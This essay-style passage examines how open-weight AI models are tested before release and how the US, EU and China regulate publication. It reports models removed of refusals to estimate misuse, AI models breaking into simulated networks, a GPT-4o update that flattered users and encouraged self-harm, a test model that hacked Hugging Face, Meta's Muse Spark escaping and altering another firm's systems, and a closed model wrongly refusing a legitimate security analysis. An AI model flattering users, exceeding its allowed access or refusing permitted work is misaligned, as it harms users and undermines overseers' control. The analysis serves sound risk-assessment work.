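The most serious form of Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle is that precaution also has victims. If a mosquito release goes wrong, journalists can find the people it hurt. But when children die of malaria while a regulator waits for another study, no one can tell which of them an earlier release would have saved, so people are unlikely to blame the regulator.

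Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). About 95 percent of the deaths were in WHO's African region, mostly among children under five. A gene drive that prevented a fifth of those African deaths would save about 116,000 lives a year. If delaying its release for another year of study had a 10 percent chance of revealing a hidden danger, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if the danger would have killed more than 1.16 million people. If the chance were 1 percent, the danger would have to kill more than 11.6 million. Ecological damage could also justify the delay, but someone would have to explain why avoiding that damage justified so many deaths.

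This is a strong argument against an open-ended ban on a working drive, although no team had one ready for open release in late 2026. The harm from delay also depends on what other ways there are to prevent malaria deaths. WHO estimates that newer bed nets, vaccines and other tools helped prevent a million deaths in 2024. Spending on malaria that year was $3.9 billion, less than half of the $9.3 billion target for 2025, so governments could save many more people by spending more, without an irreversible release.

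But the existing tools may not be enough. Malaria cases rose by about 9 million from 2023 to 2024. Mosquitoes in 48 countries resist the main insecticides used on bed nets, and at least eight African countries have confirmed or suspected resistance to malaria drugs. If these tools keep getting less effective, more people will die in each year without a working gene drive.

Releasing a gene drive too early could also lead to more deaths by making mosquitoes resistant to it. If resistance made the drive useless for ten years, the drive would fail to prevent about 1.16 million deaths. A year of tests with a 10 percent chance of preventing that setback would therefore be expected to prevent as many deaths as the delay caused, even if the regulator counted only malaria deaths.

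## Measuring an AI model before its weights are published

An AI developer can learn more from delaying a release than a gene drive team can, because it can privately test the exact files it will publish as often as it likes. But it cannot observe in advance what other people will do with those files. They may train the model further, connect it to new software and use it against real targets. Testers therefore measure what the model can do as it stands, what it could do if someone adapted it for misuse, how much it helps people, and how long its safeguards would last.

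### What a model can do

A capability test gives a model a task whose result the tester can check. The UK institute AISI compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen require only a technical background, while eight usually require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. AISI also builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to break into. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

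Biology tests for AI models mostly use harmless substitutes for dangerous work. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write out laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. The scientists then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. Because a model cannot answer by recalling a web page, this measures practical knowledge better than an exam does. The test still doesn't show whether someone with the model's advice could do the work in a laboratory.

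A model's success in these tests is stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network can do so under those conditions, but one that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also reports that Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic keeps that model's weights private, so it can restrict access if the danger turns out to be real.

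### OpenAI's adapted version of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Testing only the version it planned to publish would have been misleading, because that version refused many dangerous requests and other people could remove the refusals. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could adapt the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

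Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss once its weights were published. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and trained it further in biology and hacking with OpenAI's best methods. They then compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, they also compared them with three open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

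In biology, the adapted gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, helped run four more tests. On these, the adapted model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model.

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. On professional-level puzzles, any improvement was within the margin of error, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of them. No model, including o3, broke into any of their simulated networks without hints. The models failed mostly because they managed time poorly and stopped too early, and a short course of training in hacking did not fix this. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in any area tested, and the company published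 the model.

This was much better evidence than a count of refusals, although it depended on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also did not adapt the competing open models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench even before anyone adapted it, which fits poorly with their conclusion that it added "minimal" risk.

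OpenAI was also judging its own product, as DuPont had with PFOA. Unlike DuPont, it published its results and involved an outside tester before the release.

### How much a model helps people

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a person gains from using the model, which a high test score doesn't show. As in a drug trial, they randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups do.

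In a trial that OpenAI published in 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported a more realistic trial, in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, but the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of the models may therefore have been anywhere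 from slightly reducing the novices' chances of success to more than doubling them.

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to support a firm conclusion. If a model doubled the share of novices who succeed, from 6 to 12 percent, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Finding and supervising 700 novices takes months, by which time developers have often released better models. Uplift trials come closest to measuring the harm itself, but a developer that publishes a model less than a month after finishing it cannot run a large enough trial in that time.

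### Whether safeguards last

A refusal test measures a model's behaviour before anyone tries to change it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, seemed to resist prompts meant to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open models it had tested. CAISI added that people who run an open model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards however well it resists such prompts.

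In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough effort can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to increase the effort required. They report that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for everyone else, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

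A test of durability is only as good as the people who try to break the safeguard. If a team fails to break it in a week, the test shows only that it withstood that team for a week, and other people may put much more effort into breaking it after publication. Tse and colleagues warn that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more durable measures, because an attacker cannot restore knowledge the model never had. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. In one of them, the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. But when OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved some of its biology material, the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without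 that reduction. A regulator would therefore need to test what the filtering achieved, not just confirm that it took place. Filtering also does little to stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later, and it is harder to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. This left outsiders eleven days to test the model while Moonshot still controlled it. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, reported their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Willison (2026) reports that there are 2.8 trillion weights and that the files total 1.56 terabytes.

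The timing was better than for GLM-5.2 the month before. CAISI (2026) finished assessing that model on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published its weights.

UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 two kinds of hacking task. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns points for the stages it completes toward running arbitrary code on the target. The second was The Last Ones, which Kimi K3 attempted ten times.

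| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best closed models, but it did complete one attack. The institutes concluded that it can attack a small, weakly defended network without human help once it has access. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and if the true success rate is one in ten, 22 attempts give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

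Both results are uncertain because the samples are small. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. After 41 failures, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the model would produce a full exploit on fewer than about 7 percent of similar tasks.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately included. The institutes had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they compared Kimi K3 with models that would do more than ordinary users could get them to do.

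Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The assessment did not cover biology or test a version adapted for misuse, so it is better evidence of what Kimi K3 could do as Moonshot offered it than of what someone could do with the weights. Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, report that selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access, and that the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

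### How far open models trail closed ones

A regulator can also estimate what open models will soon be able to do from what closed models can do today. AISI matches each open model with a closed one that performs about as well and compares their release dates. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models released in February 2026 on the short hacking tasks and one released in November 2025 on the cyber ranges. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

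Kimi K3 seems to fit this range. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, close to the average of 16 that AISI had earlier reported for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months before Kimi K3.

The gap gives defenders time to use closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models that nobody monitors. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large advances that closed models made in April 2026. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best performance from them.

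Closed models have since advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder simulated company network, with stronger security and no deliberately included way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run.

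These tests had limits too. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. But AISI did not try to find the most the models could do, and called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap remained at 4 to 7 months, an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between March and June 2027. AISI's warning applies to this calculation. Developers of open models might take much longer to match an advance of this size, or might catch up sooner. The dates are useful for planning defences but are not a forecast.

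The December results also show how quickly a reassuring test result can go out of date. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, so a regulator who saw only that score would have had little warning that GPT-6 Astra would succeed every time.

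### Marginal risk and how it adds up

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds. If a serious attack has a 2 percent chance of happening next year without the release and a 2.1 percent chance with it, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. A regulator who uses this measure avoids blaming a new model for dangers that would exist anyway.

How much risk a release appears to add depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with its closed model o3. In biology, it used o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. But OpenAI can improve o3's safeguards or withdraw it, while gpt-oss will stay available. A release that adds little risk on its first day could therefore add more later, if closed models become harder to misuse. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not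 compare models systematically with existing tools, and Zhang notes that researchers often struggle to agree on a baseline.

A more serious objection is that each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose published models create a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and a regulator allows any release that raises this chance by no more than a tenth of its current level.

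| Releases | Yearly chance of a catastrophic attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 15 | 4.2% |
| 25 | 10.8% |

Each release passes the marginal test, but together they make an attack almost eleven times as likely. If the regulator had also limited the total risk to 2 percent, the eighth release would have failed. The example assumes that every release adds as much risk as the test allows and that defences never improve, so real risk could grow more slowly or fall.

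Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and advise developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of how much risk has accumulated. Marginal risk is still the right measure of how much risk refusing one release would prevent, which may be very little if an equally capable model is already public. Deciding how much total risk published models should be allowed to create requires a different measure.

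### What the tests miss

Testers may fail to bring out some of a model's abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the adapted version scored higher than OpenAI's approximate figure for human experts. The published version's score therefore reflected its refusals and gave almost no information about its knowledge.

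New tools can also make a published model more capable without changing its weights. In OpenAI's study, part of the improvement in biology came from giving gpt-oss a web browser. Zorz reports that AISI expects better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance to improve on its December results. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest a model whenever the tools around it change substantially. After publication, developers can use a new test to warn defenders but cannot withdraw the weights, so the test before publication should leave a margin for tools that don't exist yet.

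Developers miss other harms because nobody thought to test for them, just as early forecasts of CFC damage did not include the ozone hole. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. After the release, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. More tests for biology and hacking risks would not have found this fault. OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it could not have done the same for gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

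### Harm documented so far

The best-documented serious harm from open weights comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, examined about 11,000 AI-generated images from a single forum and judged almost 3,000 illegal. Testing models for hacking and biology capabilities would not have revealed this risk.

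There is less evidence on text models. Researchers have found versions trained specifically for malicious tasks, and the existence of thousands of models without safeguards shows that many people want such models. But some of those people are researchers or hobbyists, and a model's existence does not prove that anyone has used it to cause harm. As of early December 2026, no publicly known mass-casualty attack had been traced to an open model.

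That is some reassurance about older models, though investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. It is much weaker evidence about the newest models. Kimi K3, which had completed a simulated network attack on its own, had been downloadable for only about four months.

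## What developers and governments now ask for before weights are published

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a public argument over open weights. The model scored near the top of industry tests at a much lower price than comparable American models. American officials accused Moonshot of training it on the output of an American model, which Moonshot denied. The officials also floated measures against Chinese models, ranging from disclosure requirements to declaring a national emergency, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Companies and executives soon published competing proposals. Hardly any of them wanted to ban open weights altogether, and most accepted some testing. They differed mainly over what to do when the evidence does not show whether a model is dangerous.

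### Protections tied to demonstrated harm

In a statement on 24 July, NVIDIA and 24 other organisations called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard leaves release as the default and puts the burden of proof on the regulator. The signatories also argued that open weights let a business adapt a model to its own work without being locked into one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

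An incident that summer supports their case. During testing, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. According to Just Security, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines.

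An earlier essay, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), makes the fullest argument for this default. It would permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at a lower cost, and it would require a minimum level of confidence in the evidence for any restriction. Developers are not the only safeguard, since companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests and security firms can repair software. If the most capable models must all be closed, everyone else will have to rent them from a few large companies. The essay still accepts that governments could require an outside evaluation and a written justification before a model is released.

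The essay relied partly on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in August 2025, but it was out of date within a year, when an open model completed a simulated network attack on its own. In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help somebody weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence about computer security but has little bearing on biology.

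### A two-part test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, also wants publication to be the default. But in *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, he accepts that publishing weights is effectively irreversible. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached this point, though he thought it was a matter of time.

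Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on American drug approval. He now prefers to compare AI with cars, because a drug has a few intended uses while a general-purpose model has many. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers take a test, and bars can lose their licences. He would similarly make developers responsible for testing, websites for the files they host, product builders for what a model can access, and users for deliberate misuse.

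The second part of Buytaert's test is a useful check on restrictions that would achieve nothing, but it can also excuse every government from acting. If two countries each have a developer about to publish an equally dangerous model, each can say that blocking its own developer would only lead people to use the other country's model. The problem with the first part is that, under his default, a developer could publish before an uplift trial had produced clear evidence. His other safeguards would still apply, but they work best on companies that follow the law. Someone who runs a modified model privately is both the product builder and the user, and can ignore the duties of both.

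### Leaving the verdict to tests

Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban on open weights, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking risks, biological risks and the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (alignment risk). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the answers to whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce that risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

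This proposal is attractive because people who disagree about open weights can still agree to run the same tests. It requires evidence before release without presuming that open models will fail. But people must still decide how much risk is acceptable, such as whether a model that breaks into a weakly defended simulated network once in ten attempts does so too often. Laboratory tests also cannot show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more after publication, the question on which Amodei disagrees most with the industry statement.

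Amodei's critics also point to Anthropic's commercial interest, since the company sells access to closed models and competes with open ones. An article in Just Security objects to Anthropic's campaign against distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, as an indirect way of removing Chinese competitors. But the article supports Amodei's main proposal, and would require every model to pass the same safety tests before entering the American market.

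### Showing safety first

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends opening a model's weights only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Without that evidence, the developer would keep the weights private or restrict access to them. The report describes several levels of openness, so a model that fails the standard for publication could still be available in some other form.

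Their best argument is that the lack of known disasters is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. They also cite research in which ordinary users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. A regulator who looks only for deliberate misuse could therefore underestimate the risk.

Supporters of open weights can reply that capable models may never meet this standard, because developers would mostly have to show that their models lack dangerous abilities, and tests can rarely show that. AI Frontiers adds that such rules favour closed developers, who can promise to monitor users and correct mistakes. This puts open models at a real disadvantage, though partly because closed developers can in fact do those things. The standard would be fairer if the regulator specified in advance which tests and results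 would count as credible evidence.

### Whether policy should wait for evidence

A wider dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy underlies these proposals. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The researchers therefore want the first AI rules to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models, documenting them and giving outside researchers access.

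In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend the term "evidence-based AI policy". They want policymakers to base rules on credible evidence and to help produce that evidence faster. Governments could encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

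The two articles agree on most of what a government should do first. Their proposals can be adopted despite the objection that nobody knows enough to regulate, because requiring testing or disclosure does not assume that a model is dangerous. But neither list settles what to do if a developer wants to publish a model next month, before the new evidence arrives. If the default is release, a government that keeps it while waiting for evidence is allowing a publication that cannot be undone.

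### The American policy of 2024

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the American president, studied whether to restrict the publication of model weights. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. The agency recommended leaving publication as the default while the government collected evidence, compared it with thresholds set for each risk, and considered acting when a threshold was crossed. The government would have to show "significant evidence of risk" before restricting weights.

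NTIA also argued that a ban would stop people from learning about open models. The objection is that some of this learning would come from releases nobody could take back. NTIA's partial answer was to test the most capable closed models and treat the results as a warning of what open models would soon be able to do. It called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". AISI's estimate of this lag for 2026 is 4 to 7 months, which is less time than most governments take to write a rule, so officials would need to have thresholds and a response ready before a closed model crossed those thresholds. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

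Size was a poor guide to which models to watch. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights outperformed the earlier Llama 2 model with 70 billion on several tests. The president's 2023 order on AI had used a threshold of "tens of billions" of weights, which would have covered the Llama 2 model but not the smaller Llama 3 model.

### The voluntary review

By August 2026 the Trump administration had set up a review of advanced AI models before release. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that little about the review was public, but that it apparently excluded open models. MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse could face export controls.

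*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June order from the Commerce Department that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. No government could have caused a worldwide shutdown of a model whose weights were already public.

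Because of the exclusion, the stricter procedure applied only to models the government could still stop. MacCarthy illustrates the problem with Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which MacCarthy sees as no reason to exempt it from the same tests. Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy answers that closed models' safeguards can fail too. A better answer is to test what the model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

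### The bills of late 2026

Several proposals in Congress would replace the voluntary review with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House drafted the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act of July. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

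| Proposal | Default | Who tests | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Independent organisations | The regulator withholds approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Release only if the model meets government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Release allowed, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | The government finds the model dangerous |
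| Anthropic's draft | Release allowed | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Özcan and colleagues recommend, because it would require approval for a release. But how strict a licensing system is depends on what applicants have to show to get a licence.

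In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. The draft would also give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then the government would have mainly the emergency power, and for open weights it would have to use that power before the developer published the files. If open models keep their recent pace, they will catch up with the best closed models of December 2026 long before the 18 months end.

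The threshold in Anthropic's draft seems badly suited to open weights. A model published today could help with an attack two years from now, a risk that is hard to call imminent. The draft also describes how bad the harm must be, but published accounts of it mention no minimum probability. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is. In the draft's defence, a narrow power is harder for a government to abuse, and Anthropic says the draft represents policies it has advocated openly since June.

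The effect of two other proposals depends heavily on procedure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate every frontier model before release but cannot block the release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so a model could go out untested when the agency is busy or short of staff. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make release illegal unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that this explicitly includes open-source release. The developer would have to hand over the weights and training data if asked, so the evidence would at least exist before publication.

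Some drafts also count near misses as safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft with the AI laws of California and New York, and finds that the federal draft does not require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident. However, reporting rules of this kind will produce less information about open models than about closed ones, because developers of open models cannot see most of what users do with them.

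### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets developers publish weights without prior approval. It exempts open models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk", the law's term for risks that could affect the whole Union. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

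A developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed, must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, so the developer is responsible for gathering evidence. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission uses to judge compliance, asks developers to define in advance how much risk they will accept. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recommends stronger safeguards and clearer documentation before an open release, because developers will find it hard to monitor the model afterwards.

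Training compute is easy to count, but a threshold based on it can miss capable models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight used for each token (a word or part of a word) the model trains on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model from 2024, uses about 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In the United States, the July version of the FRONTIER Act set its threshold at 10^26, according to Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which is about 30 times what DeepSeek-V3 used. Newer models often use more compute, but better training methods keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability.

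Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, a recall could stop law-abiding companies in Europe from offering it but would not remove private copies, so preventing harm depends mostly on the developer's assessment before publication.

### China

China regulates AI services strictly by default but has allowed developers to publish weights. Just Security explains that before offering a model to the public in China, a company must submit it to the national internet regulator and show that it meets the country's content rules. Those rules mainly cover what a model tells its users, so the review is a poor test of whether its weights could help a hacker or a bioweapons maker elsewhere.

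In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Because of that second point, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took the speech as a commitment to open weights. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that it did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change its mind. For now, open models bring Chinese companies attention and customers, and people abroad can use them despite the shortage of chips in China.

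### Free speech

A US law that requires permission before publication may be a "prior restraint" on speech, which courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The closest precedent for a rule about publishing weights is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, partly because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question was never fully settled. Nobody can read billions of weights the way people read source code, so a court might decide that a rule about weights regulates what a machine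 does rather than what a person expresses.

If weights count as speech, the burden of proof could shift to the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and prove its case there. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a separate Senate draft that would instead leave the company to challenge a block in court. Later rulings set looser requirements for permits that do not depend on what a speaker says, so the *Freedman* rules might not apply. A firm deadline for the government's decision would probably help any licensing law survive a court challenge, but the government would need enough testers to meet it. Without them, it would either lose its chance to test or delay publication without evidence.

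### Publication from abroad

A country can require tests only from developers under its jurisdiction. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but neither government could have ordered Moonshot to keep them private. Amodei similarly argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models, as some have proposed, would protect American AI companies from competition but do little about misuse, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

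MacCarthy thinks a ban on models that fail their tests could work because people need somewhere to download the weights and powerful computers to run them, and Hugging Face and the largest cloud companies are subject to American law. A banned model would be as unattractive to ordinary users as other illegal goods online. This is a fair answer to the claim that enforcement is impossible, but the ban would most easily deter the users least likely to cause a catastrophe. It would do more against attackers who need to rent hardware than against a foreign state or a well-funded group that has its own.

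For that reason, Amodei, MacCarthy and Just Security all want China to take part in testing. Governments might agree more easily on biological weapons than on anything else, because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. The United States and China were due to begin talks on AI in September 2026. MacCarthy argues that the American government gave up a bargaining tool when it left open models out of its own review, because it could have made access to its market depend on passing the same tests.

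## Which evidence standards carry over to model weights

Regulators of animals, plants, chemicals and gene drives have tried six evidence standards that could also be used to decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights. They are demonstrated harm, a record of harm elsewhere, a measurable trait, a scored cut-off, staged testing and proof of safety by the releaser. The reasons each one worked or failed may not hold for weights. The rules for weights below, and the verdicts on two models that follow them, are inferred from the older cases and do not come from any law or published framework.

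### Comparisons people have already drawn

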